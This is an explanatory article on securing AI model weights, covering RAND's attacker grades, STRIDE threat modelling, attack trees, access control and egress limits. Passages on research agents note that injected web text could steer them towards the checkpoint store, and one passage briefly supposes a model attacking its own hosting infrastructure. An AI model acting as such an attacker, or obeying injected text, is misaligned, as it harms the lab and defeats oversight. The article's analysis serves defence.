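# Cybersecurity at AI labs compared with mature security engineering

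## What is being protected, from whom, and how maturity is judged

Cybersecurity at AI labs is the work of protecting the computers, software, data and trained models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use to build and run their AI systems. The older discipline of security engineering comes from armed forces, banks, software makers and cloud providers, which have spent half a century working out how to defend valuable systems against attackers. Much of what they learned is now in textbooks and government standards, but the labs grew quickly, and those standards were not written with trained models in mind.

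The asset being protected is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. In March 2023, shortly after Meta began sharing its language model LLaMA with approved researchers, somebody posted the weights online, and Meta could not get them back. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites the leak in *Securing AI Model Weights*, the source of much of the field's vocabulary.

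### From the training cluster to the user

A model is trained on a training cluster, a very large group of accelerators (specialised chips, mostly GPUs) on a fast shared network. During training the weights are split across the chips' memory and change at every step. Hardware fails often at this scale, so the training software regularly saves the weights to shared storage as a checkpoint from which the run can restart. By the end of training the checkpoint store holds many versions of the model, and any of the later ones would be worth stealing.

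Copies spread from there. Researchers load checkpoints to adapt and study them, and staff use the model internally. The public reaches it through inference servers, the machines that hold the weights in memory and answer users' requests. RAND counts five environments that need protection: training, research on large trained models, internal deployment, the public programming interface (API), and "on-premises" deployment, where another organisation runs the model itself. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) describes a setup close to the last of these, in which its Venado supercomputer runs OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. The model-hosting infrastructure is all the machines, networks, storage and software that these copies pass through, whoever owns them.

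The last step, from storage into a server, matters most for security. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a reference design for it. The weights are stored encrypted in the cloud, and a separate key management system holds the key. A server copies the encrypted file and sends the key management system a signed proof of which program it is running. If the proof is valid, the server receives the key, decrypts the weights and loads the model. This design is for careful operators, and a lab's everyday research machines may load weights with far fewer checks.

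Many people handle the model along this route, starting with researchers, who need a lot of access. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* calls unreleased weights "paramount to protect" and also says researchers must have enough access to the computing infrastructure to be productive. Most arguments about security inside a lab are about how to balance these two demands.

Software agents now work alongside the researchers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the company's internal deployments of frontier models and its frontier reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) among its riskiest workloads, because they can combine strong capabilities with "access to tools, sensitive systems, and internal or external networks". An agent that holds a researcher's credentials can do what the researcher can do,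 and so can an outsider who tricks the agent. Jailbreaks and similar attacks on a model's behaviour are otherwise a separate subject from the theft of weights, but they can become a means of theft when the agent has access to the weights.

Cloud providers' staff are the next group. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that even when these staff cannot log in to a customer's machines, someone can still shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a service through the "control plane", a set of administrative interfaces. Some providers restrict their operators' access, but outsiders find these restrictions hard to verify. Labs are also using more providers. The newsletter writer elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic has had partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft since November 2025, and that it trains and deploys models on several families of chip, each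 with its own security architecture. OpenAI has been adding outside GPU providers "at massive scale", according to a summary in ZenML's *LLMOps database* of a 2026 talk by two OpenAI engineers.

Vendors are the outermost group. They include data-labelling companies, whose workers write sample answers and grade a model's outputs, and testing firms, which probe models before release. Neither job normally requires access to the weights, but these workers may see unreleased models and confidential instructions, and their accounts give attackers another way into the developer's systems.

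### Why weights are an awkward thing to guard

Model weights are small enough to copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes, which fits on a single consumer drive. Transferring that much data would take about 27 minutes at ten gigabits a second, or almost two days at a hundred megabits. RAND argues that a file of terabytes is still big enough for a defender to notice or slow down its copying, whereas an engineer can simply memorize a model's architecture. Both views seem partly right, and which matters more depends on whether the lab has limited how much data can leave its network and how fast, which is known as egress control.

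Training a model also costs far more than using it. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with a finished model. Those figures are old, but the gap they illustrate makes theft attractive. A thief still needs hardware and the model's architecture, though the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on the theft of research know-how, contrasts stolen weights, which work at once, with a stolen training method, which helps only a group that has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it.

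A developer cannot disable a stolen copy of its model the way a bank cancels a stolen card or an administrator changes a password. The developer's monitoring and account bans work only on its own servers, and the thief can retrain the copy to remove its refusals. Mature organisations put great effort into recovery because they rightly assume that some attacks will succeed. Once weights have been stolen, however, recovery can do little beyond restoring the developer's own systems, so prevention and early detection matter more.

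Model weights are harder to protect in use than cryptographic keys. A bank can seal a key inside a tamper-resistant module that signs messages and never releases the key. No equivalent device yet exists for a frontier model. Inference computes with the weights themselves, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge techniques for computing on encrypted data too immature for the scale and speed required. Readable weights therefore sit in memory wherever the model is running, on many machines that must stay reachable from the internet. Special hardware can block even the server's own operating system from reading the weights, which reduces the number of parties with access but doesn't remove the readable copy. RAND notes that most people and programs that use a model need only its outputs, so a developer can put a narrow interface between them and the weights.

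### The canon of security engineering

Little of the advice that applies here is new. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, set out eight design principles. One is least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the access its task needs. Another is separation of privilege, under which access requires two keys instead of one. It is an early form of today's rule that a second person must approve a sensitive action. Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, first published in 2001, covers topics from cryptography to burglar alarms and gives as much weight to people's incentives as to mechanisms.

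Microsoft and Google have both written down how they apply such ideas. Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, compulsory for most of its products since 2004, adds security work to every stage of making software, from design to maintenance. Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) describes how to design, run and repair huge fleets of machines. It is probably the closest of all these texts to a lab's daily circumstances.

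The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplies the checklists. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls, its Secure Software Development Framework covers how to write software, and its Cybersecurity Framework covers how to organise security work as a whole. These carry over to AI better than one might expect. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a specification for the strictest protection of AI systems, is an overlay on 800-53, which it calls "the standard choice for high-security organizations", and specifies only what is new or different.

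In this tradition, a mature organisation has the right tools, applies its security rules everywhere, enforces them through software and checks that they still hold. A less mature one may require a hardware key at login for most employees but forget its contractors, or the automated accounts that programs use. Some standards grade maturity explicitly. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has a four-stage maturity model for "zero trust", the practice of trusting no request merely because it comes from inside the network. The stages are Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal, and RAND asks for them in that order at its first four security levels.

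### Attacker grades and security levels

How secure a system is depends on who is attacking it. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others, and sorted attacks into five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each grade has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, and a system at that level should withstand attacks up to that grade. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the grades in full.

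| Attacker grade | Comparable effort | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | SL1: can likely thwart these attempts |
| OC2, professional and opportunistic | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely thwart most of them |
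| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; the insider already has access | SL3: can likely thwart them |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from varied professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state powers such as intercepting communications | SL4: can likely thwart most of them |
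| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of them |

The grades describe operations, so the same organisation can appear in more than one row. A capable hacker group that attacks targets at random counts as OC2. An intelligence service can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year and reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. For a lab, how much a powerful state wants its particular model therefore matters more than whether that state is interested at all.

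The levels are also unevenly spaced. Budgets rise tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. The third level covers both outside criminals and insiders (people with legitimate access who misuse it, or whose access someone else takes over). RAND groups them because robust defence against either costs about the same. SL2 therefore leaves insiders out, although RAND ranks them among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

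RAND describes SL2 as mainly the fundamentals and current industry best practice, applied comprehensively. A company's security could therefore be mature by ordinary standards and still reach only the second of five levels. In 2024 RAND considered SL5, the level meant to withstand top-priority state operations, impossible to achieve. It also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

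How firm are the levels? The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Higher up they split badly: some thought the SL3 measures sufficient against every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The definitions are loose as well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that RAND gives numbers for the attacker but no probability for the word "likely", and it quotes one developer's promise of security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2", which loosens things further. RAND itself offers its lists of measures as calibration and disclaims any role as a compliance regime. It also leaves open which level a given model needs. Even so, the scale is the nearest thing the field has to a common ruler. (RAND's 2026 follow-up renames the levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to tell them apart from a parallel scale for research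 know-how. The older names remain in wide use.)

### What the evidence can show

Outsiders cannot measure a lab's security level directly, so they have to infer it from what developers publish, what auditors and outside raters conclude, what security researchers manage to break into, and what real attackers have done.

Developers' own documents are good evidence of what a company intends and what it is willing to be held to. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, though most such risk management remains voluntary. A control's absence from these documents proves little, since a lab has good reasons to keep details of its defences from attackers. A stated control also doesn't prove that the control is applied everywhere, and one forgotten copy of the weights on a weaker machine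 can defeat an otherwise excellent system.

In an audit, someone from outside the company examines its systems directly. A RAND study of how sectors including nuclear, chemical and health care enforce security standards lists verification of compliance as one of four foundations of a working regime, alongside capable institutions, clear requirements and enforcement. But an audit covers a defined set of systems over a defined period, so a certificate for the product that business customers use may not cover the research cluster that holds the newest weights. Outside raters usually have less information than auditors. If they work mainly from public documents, they can give the same score to a careless company and one that just discloses little.

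A successful break-in by researchers proves that a particular route was open on a particular day. Failed attempts prove little, and few people publish them. Researchers also pick targets that the law and the company's rules allow, and they tend to stop once they have demonstrated a weakness. Their work is therefore better evidence about a lab's outer systems than about the defences around its model weights.

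Real incidents show what attackers try and how a company responds, which no document can, but known incidents are an incomplete record of attacks. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, and most intrusions by such groups go on for years before anyone finds them. RAND concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate the most advanced attacks. Incident counts are also a poor way to compare companies, because a lab that watches its systems closely and reports what it finds will have a longer list than one that notices nothing.

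## Threat modelling for a model-hosting service

A threat model is a written account of what a system protects, who might attack it, how they could get in, and what its defenders have chosen to leave out. Software companies try to write one while they are still designing a product, when mistakes are easy to fix. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes the current method. Engineers list the assets (Microsoft's examples include machine learning models), diagram how data moves through the system, work out what an attacker could do at each point, and track the fixes. Microsoft suggests reserving at least two hours for the meeting and expects the group to spend the first hour agreeing on how the system works.

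The example below applies this method to an imaginary lab that rents machines from a cloud provider and serves one model to the public. A real lab has many more parts, but this setup is enough to show where the weights are exposed.

### The service and its trust boundaries

A user's request arrives from the internet at a gateway, which checks the user's key and rejects malformed requests. The gateway passes the request to a scheduler, which picks an inference server with spare capacity. That server computes an answer and sends it back along the same path.

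Users never see most of the system behind a model-hosting service. Each inference server fetches the weights from the checkpoint store when it starts, and the training cluster writes new checkpoints to the same store. Researchers use their laptops to start training runs, read logs and load checkpoints for experiments. A build system turns source code, much of it from outside the lab, into the programs that run on all these machines. The cloud provider's management layer, or control plane, sits beneath everything. Vendors have their own accounts on some of these systems.

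A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. According to Microsoft, calls across a boundary often need a check of who is calling and what they may do, and the receiving side may have to treat incoming data as hostile. One boundary lies between the internet and the gateway. Another lies between the gateway and the inference servers, because the machines that hold the weights have to process text written by strangers. Staff laptops create a third, since employees use them to browse the web and open email attachments, and can also use them to send commands to the training cluster. The build system is a fourth case because it takes in code from strangers and sends out programs that every other machine trusts.

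The threat model also needs a boundary for outside testers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps the risks of giving evaluators access, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It sorts access into six types, from sending queries to using the lab's computing infrastructure, and rates the severity of seven risks for each type. The risks include model theft and "access persistence", where a tester's access outlasts the job.

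The diagram also shows the path the weights take, from the training cluster to the store and then to inference servers and research machines. They never need to pass through the gateway, a laptop or the build system, so the lab can treat any copy found there as a fault.

### Six kinds of threat

The team then uses the diagram to look for threats. The best-known checklist is STRIDE, an acronym for six classes of threat. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) proposed it to Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products*. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, describes the later practice of "STRIDE per element", in which the team goes through the diagram's elements one by one and asks which classes apply to each. The table gives one threat per class for the example service.

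| Class | Meaning | Example in the model-hosting service |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | An outsider logs in to the training cluster with a researcher's stolen credentials |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | An intruder alters the serving program in the build system, and every inference server installs the altered version |
| Repudiation | Doing something and being able to deny it | An administrator copies a checkpoint and deletes the log entry |
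| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not see it | An employee of the cloud provider duplicates a disk that holds an unencrypted checkpoint |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Someone floods the gateway with expensive requests until paying users get no answers |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that one was not given | A user's request triggers a flaw in the serving software and lets the user run commands on a machine that holds the weights |

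Only the information disclosure example is itself a theft of weights. The stolen login, the altered program and the flaw in the serving software are ways to carry out that theft, and deleting the log entry hides it afterwards. The classes overlap in general, and Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* says that they are not a rigorous classification. This does little harm because the classes are meant to stop a team from forgetting threats such as log deletion, which a team thinking only about theft would probably overlook.

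Microsoft recommends STRIDE for novices but warns that it is no substitute for thinking like an attacker, which includes questioning one's own assumptions. It also asks for more detail than a table cell can hold. A well-written threat includes the attacker, any preconditions, the attacker's actions and the consequences. For the example service, one entry might describe a contractor at a testing firm who keeps querying an unreleased model through an account the lab forgot to close after an evaluation, and passes what he learns to a competitor. With this much detail, the lab can see that such accounts need an expiry date.

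STRIDE lists threats but doesn't show which matter most or how they combine, so finding a system's weakest link takes a different tool. Kohnfelder and Garg had already noted that a system is typically no more secure than its weakest link, and that in sophisticated attacks one minor break-in leads to another.

### An attack tree for stealing the weights

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath, each broken down into smaller steps. Schneier popularised the method in *Attack Trees* (1999). *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey, traces it to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss introduced in 1991, which resemble the fault trees of safety engineering. The survey counts more than 30 later approaches.

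The branches of a tree combine in two ways. At an OR node any one branch is enough, so the attacker's cost is that of the cheapest branch. At an AND node the attacker needs every branch, so the costs add up. Here is a small tree for the example service. **All the costs are invented**:

- Copy the weights (OR)
  - Use a stolen login: $50,000 (AND)
    - Obtain a researcher's login: $20,000
    - Move the file out of the network unnoticed: $30,000
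  - Exploit a flaw in the serving software: $300,000 (AND)
    - Find or buy the flaw: $270,000
    - Move the file out of the network unnoticed: $30,000
  - Bribe an insider to carry the file out on a drive: $2 million

The attacker can use a stolen login for $50,000, a software flaw for $300,000 or a bribe for $2 million, so the attack costs $50,000. If the lab starts requiring a hardware key at every login, and this raises the cost of the stolen-login route to $5 million, the attacker switches to the software flaw and the attack costs $300,000. Raising the cost of the login route above $300,000 therefore adds no protection until the lab also deals with the flaw. The cheapest route is then the bribe, at $2 million.

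Schneier's own example, a safe, works the same way. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner raises the cost of a bribe to $80,000 by paying that person more, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to make threats.

The lab can also use the tree to find a single defence that makes several attacks more expensive. Two of the three routes include moving the file out of the network. If limits on outgoing data raise the cost of that step from $30,000 to $1 million, the login route costs $1.02 million and the software flaw route costs $1.27 million. The cheapest attack then costs about twenty times as much as before, even though the lab has fixed neither the logins nor the software. These limits don't affect a bribed insider with a drive, so the lab still needs physical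 controls.

These figures assume an attacker who pays for everything. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a textbook account of the method, notes that the costs might be very different for a skilled cracker who does the work himself, and that estimates of time may then be more useful. A disgruntled researcher doesn't need to bribe anyone, so the third route costs him little more than the drive. An intelligence service may already know of a suitable flaw. The second route would then cost it only the $30,000 needed to move the file, which is less than the stolen login costs, so the new hardware keys would not raise its costs.

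RAND notes that cost estimates in general depend on who the attacker is. A flaw in the Chrome browser might cost an estimated $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that has already paid for it can reuse it repeatedly for far less. A lab therefore needs to recalculate its attack tree for each kind of attacker it worries about. Schneier also assigns the branches other values, such as the probability of success or the need for special equipment, and these are probably more informative than cost when the attacker is a state.

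### RAND's 38 routes

The example tree has three routes, while RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 in nine categories and is the most thorough public catalogue of ways to steal a model. RAND collected candidates from the literature and expert interviews, and kept those for which it found evidence of use against a real digital system. It also kept routes that most of the experts who commented thought new but likely, such as several AI-specific ones, and routes for which several experts testified to real cases that were not public, such as a few techniques used by states. The list therefore leans towards methods that somebody already knows about, and RAND assumes that others exist.

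The experts then helped score how feasible each route was for each of the five attacker grades, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (top-priority state operations). They saw draft scores, proposed changes and debated them in workshops. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. The table counts the routes in each category that scored above 1.

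| Category | Routes | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
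| Physical access | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| **All routes** | **38** | **10** | **15** | **29** | **37** | **38** |

Even amateurs have ten attack routes, including all four that involve credentials. The largest increase is at OC3, the grade that covers organised criminals and insiders, where the number of routes nearly doubles and bribery and extortion go from a score of 1 to 4. But the OC3 scores overstate what any one attacker at that grade can do, because RAND scored each route for whichever member of the grade was best at it. A criminal group may be good at finding unknown flaws and an employee may have direct access to the machines, but few attackers have both advantages.

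In RAND's table, nine routes score 1 for everyone below OC4, though its text gives the number as eight. They include planting a job candidate, armed break-ins, and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions. Military takeover of a site comes last, with a score of 2 for OC5 and 1 for everyone else.

RAND's scores assume an average technology company as the victim, with security at SL1, the lowest of RAND's five levels, so a well-defended lab should do better. RAND also counted any attack that directly helped the attacker towards the weights as a success, even if several more steps remained. An attack with a score of 1 can still succeed, especially if it is repeated. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵).

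The experts agreed fairly well on ordinary digital attacks. Their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. They also varied widely on what states can do, as they did on the higher security levels. Most of the experts agreed that nobody could be sure about the AI-specific routes. RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The table is best used to check whether a lab has missed a route, because its scores are not precise enough to use as probabilities in an attack tree.

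The scores are also going out of date. RAND marked seven routes as likely to change very quickly: social engineering (tricking people), password cracking and the five AI-specific ones. It did not mark the exploitation of known software flaws, yet AI seems to have changed that a great deal. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reused hacking exercises that RAND had earlier given to human participants. People with 2025 chatbots and up to eight hours had almost never solved the harder ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code solved each exercise in under an hour, with prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, for less than $20 in total. The targets were passive, with no defenders watching, so the result doesn't show that a novice could steal from a lab with active defenders. It does suggest that the scores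 in the OC1 column are now too low and that attack trees using 2024 prices need updating.

### Where a lab differs from an ordinary web service

Much of the example so far would also fit an online shop with a valuable database. The shop's security team would recognise the gateway, the build system and the stolen logins, but three features of a lab would be unfamiliar to them.

#### Researchers need broad access

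An online shop can keep most of its programmers away from customer data because they can test their code on made-up records. A lab can't restrict access as much, because its researchers have to load the strongest model to study or adapt it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who list 44 routes for stealing research know-how, note that risk grows with the number of employees and contractors who work with a secret. They also report that experts rated several routes feasible even for amateurs, such as exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and former employees. These succeed mainly through the defender's own lapses. In the example service, the boundary between the staff laptops and the training cluster therefore deserves at least as much attention as the gateway.

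#### The cloud's owner may be a rival

Most companies treat their cloud provider as a supplier that wants to keep their business. A lab's provider may also be training a competing model, as Google, one of Anthropic's providers, does with Gemini. In October 2023, OpenAI's trust boundary included Microsoft. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports OpenAI's statement that month that it did not distribute its unreleased weights outside the company and "our technology partner Microsoft".

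A cloud company seems unlikely to steal from a lab, since it would risk its whole business with other customers. A single dishonest employee, or an intruder who has reached the cloud's management layer, is a more plausible threat. Microsoft, itself a cloud provider, says engineers should challenge the assumption that cloud services are inherently trustworthy. A lab may still rely on its provider, but the threat model should record whether it is relying on a contract or on a technical barrier, because a contract doesn't stop an intruder.

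#### AI agents hold credentials

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* points out that traditional threat modelling grew up around software with known code paths and fairly stable ways of failing. A team can examine that code in advance, but an agent chooses its own steps and may treat text it reads as an instruction. If a research agent with access to the checkpoint store also reads web pages, anyone who writes one of those pages has a possible route to the store, and an ordinary diagram would show only a harmless flow of text. Microsoft's *Threat modeling AI* warns that tools, memory and agents widen the damage from a failure, and that failures often occur where components meet.

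Agents can also leak information without an attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a lab's code may show restricted material to an employee who isn't authorized to see it. In STRIDE terms this is information disclosure, even though every login is genuine.

In a more unusual scenario, the model itself is the attacker. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work. Respondents ranked threat models for AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure fifth for cost-effectiveness, and permission frameworks for agents third for importance. The paper discloses that several of the people behind it work for firms that sell security testing or agent monitoring. In the example, the model already runs on machines inside the network, so the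 gateway does nothing to stop it, and what it can reach depends on the credentials the lab has given it.

### Deciding which attackers to leave out

No lab can defend against all 38 routes at every grade of attacker, so every threat model leaves something out. The long-standing rule is to state these omissions openly. Kohnfelder and Garg acknowledged in 1999 that Microsoft's products could do very little against a rogue administrator with "godlike powers". They still required each team to identify the threats its product did not address and give clear reasons. Internet standards have a similar requirement. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, ask authors to explain which attacks are out of scope, and a later correction in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* changes this to "in and out of scope".

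RAND follows the rule in its own work. It leaves out the poisoning of training data because it considers this less likely to be part of a theft of weights. Most of its analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government that steals in secret, and it warns that a lab will have a significantly harder time if its own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations at home. A reader who disagrees with either choice can see what it affects. Anthropic has also named classes of attacker that its safeguards do not cover.

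A lab can justify excluding military takeover from its threat model much more easily than excluding insiders. Even OC5 scores only 2 for a takeover, no company could afford to defend against one, and that defence is the job of the armed forces. But RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, so a lab can't dismiss the threat as remote. It can argue only that the necessary controls would slow research too much to be justified by protecting the current model, and that argument weakens as models become more capable.

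A lab that leaves states out of its threat model can drop the nine attack routes that only states can use, but it still has to defend against the other 29, which are also open to criminals or insiders. A lab that leaves out insiders and drops the measures against them also weakens its defence against outsiders. The lab's systems treat an outsider with a stolen login as an employee, and RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who masquerade as them.

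The reasons for excluding an attacker from a threat model can become outdated. Schneier expects the values in an attack tree to change as attacks get easier and information improves, and Microsoft tells engineers to test their assumptions against current threats and the value of what they are protecting. For a lab, the threats and the value of what it is protecting can both change within months, so it makes sense to review the list of excluded attackers before each new frontier model goes into the checkpoint store.

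## Access control and isolation around model weights

After a lab decides which attackers to defend against, it has to decide which people and programs may access the weights. Most of the rules for this are fifty years old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, so designers should follow principles that tend to make flaws rarer and less serious. Applying four of their eight principles to a model-hosting service leads to most of the controls a modern security team would ask for.

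### Four principles and the controls they imply

Under fail-safe defaults, a system should "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that a faulty rule that grants permission tends to refuse a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a faulty rule that excludes people tends to let somebody in, and nobody may notice.

Every new employee, program and machine should therefore start with no access to the weights. The principle also rules out standing access, meaning permission that stays in place when nobody is using it. A researcher who needs a checkpoint requests access and gets it for a few hours. The lab applies the same principle to its network by dividing it into segments (offices, training cluster, checkpoint store, inference servers) and blocking all traffic between them except for listed connections. It also blocks outbound internet traffic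 except to destinations it has individually approved. If an engineer forgets to list a connection that a training job needs, the job fails and someone fixes the list that afternoon, whereas a connection that someone forgot to block in an open network can go unnoticed for years.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and Saltzer and Schroeder include access during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Model weights are read when a training run restarts from a checkpoint after a hardware failure, and when a technician restores a backup. A lab can carefully check researchers' access to the weights but overlook these two cases.

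The modern form of this principle is zero trust. *Foundational Security Practices*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says that a lab must always combine network controls with checks on the identity and device behind each request.

For a person, the identity check should use a hardware key, a small device that signs each login. The signature is tied to the address of the real login page, so an attacker who tricks an employee with a fake page gets nothing reusable. The device check admits only laptops that the lab has registered and keeps up to date. Programs also need identities. When an inference server requests weights from the checkpoint store, each side presents a certificate to prove which service it is. Without this check, an intruder who reached any machine in the right segment could request the weights.

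Checking permissions on every request is slow, so engineers are tempted to store the result of a check and reuse it. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to be sceptical of this, because the stored result may be out of date. A login credential is one such stored result. If it lasts an hour, an employee dismissed at ten o'clock may keep access until eleven. A password in a configuration file works until somebody changes it, which is why the Frontier Model Forum advises against static credentials. Short lifetimes don't stop a quick theft, though, because a thief with a fast connection can copy a whole model in well under an hour.

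Least privilege limits what each credential can do. An inference server needs to read the one model it serves, but not to change it or read any other. A training job needs to write its own checkpoints. A research agent can have its own credentials, narrower than those of the researcher who started it. These limits reduce the damage from any one mistake. They also shorten investigations because, as Saltzer and Schroeder point out, only the programs that held a privilege need an audit when its misuse is suspected.

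Separation of privilege means requiring two keys to open a lock. Different people or organisations can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. A lab can apply this to data by storing the encrypted weights in one system and the decryption key in another, with different administrators. It can also apply the principle to decisions.

### Requiring a second person

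Two-party authorization requires a second person to approve a sensitive action before it happens. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a version in which an employee who wants access to weights logs in with a physical security key, writes a justification and waits for someone else to approve the request. The permission then expires automatically.

This example and the table use invented inputs to show how much the second person helps. Suppose each of the two people has a 5 percent chance of being under an attacker's control, through bribery, blackmail or a stolen login, and that the two chances are independent. The attacker then has a 0.25 percent chance of controlling both, a twentieth of the risk from one person. But some failures can affect both people at once, such as the same malware on both laptops or an intruder taking over the login system they both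 use. The table adds a 1 percent chance of such a shared cause.

| Who must agree | Calculation | Chance that the attacker gets access |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 | 5.95% |
| Two people | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05² | 1.25% |
| Two people, where an honest approver waves through 20% of bad requests | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.24 | 2.2% |

When both approvers can fail from a shared cause, adding the second cuts the risk by a factor of less than five instead of twenty. Most of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Halving each person's individual risk to 2.5 percent lowers the total only from 1.25 to 1.06 percent, while halving the shared cause lowers it to 0.75 percent. A lab would therefore reduce risk more by ensuring that no single administrator can change the approval rules than by giving the approvers another training course.

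Careless approvals also increase the risk. In the last row, an honest approver approves one in five malicious requests, perhaps because forty similar requests arrived that day. The approver therefore fails 24 percent of the time (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), and the total risk nearly doubles.

These figures describe one fixed pair, but an attacker can choose whom to corrupt, so the size of the group also matters. If any two people in a group of ten can approve each other's requests, and each independently has the same 5 percent risk of compromise, the chance that the attacker controls at least two of them is 8.6 percent. If all ten could act alone, the attacker would need only one of them, and the chance would be 40 percent. Shortening the list of approvers from ten to five reduces the chance of two compromised members to 2.3 percent.

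Two-party authorization also covers only the requests that people make. Inference servers load weights automatically, thousands of times if the service is large, so nobody can approve each load by hand. Instead, a second person has to review the loading program and any change to it.

### Limits on outgoing data

Egress limits slow down a thief who gets past these controls. Copying the two terabytes of a trillion-parameter model takes 4.4 hours at one gigabit a second, so a thief could start after the security team goes home and finish before it returns. Limiting the connection to ten megabits a second lengthens the copy to 18.5 days.

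The delay helps only if someone detects the theft before the copy is complete. A lab that expects to discover an intruder within a week has to keep total outflow below about 26 megabits a second to prevent a complete copy from leaving in that time. If discovery takes a year, the limit falls to about half a megabit a second, which is slower than an old home broadband line. The thief can also shrink the file first by rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 4, which lowers the model's quality somewhat but reduces the transfer time from 18.5 days to less than five.

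Saltzer and Schroeder discuss a related idea called compromise recording, in which a reliable record that information has leaked can sometimes replace measures to prevent the leak. For example, an army that learns the enemy has its plan can draw up another. A lab has no such remedy for stolen weights, so detecting the theft after the transfer is complete is of little use.

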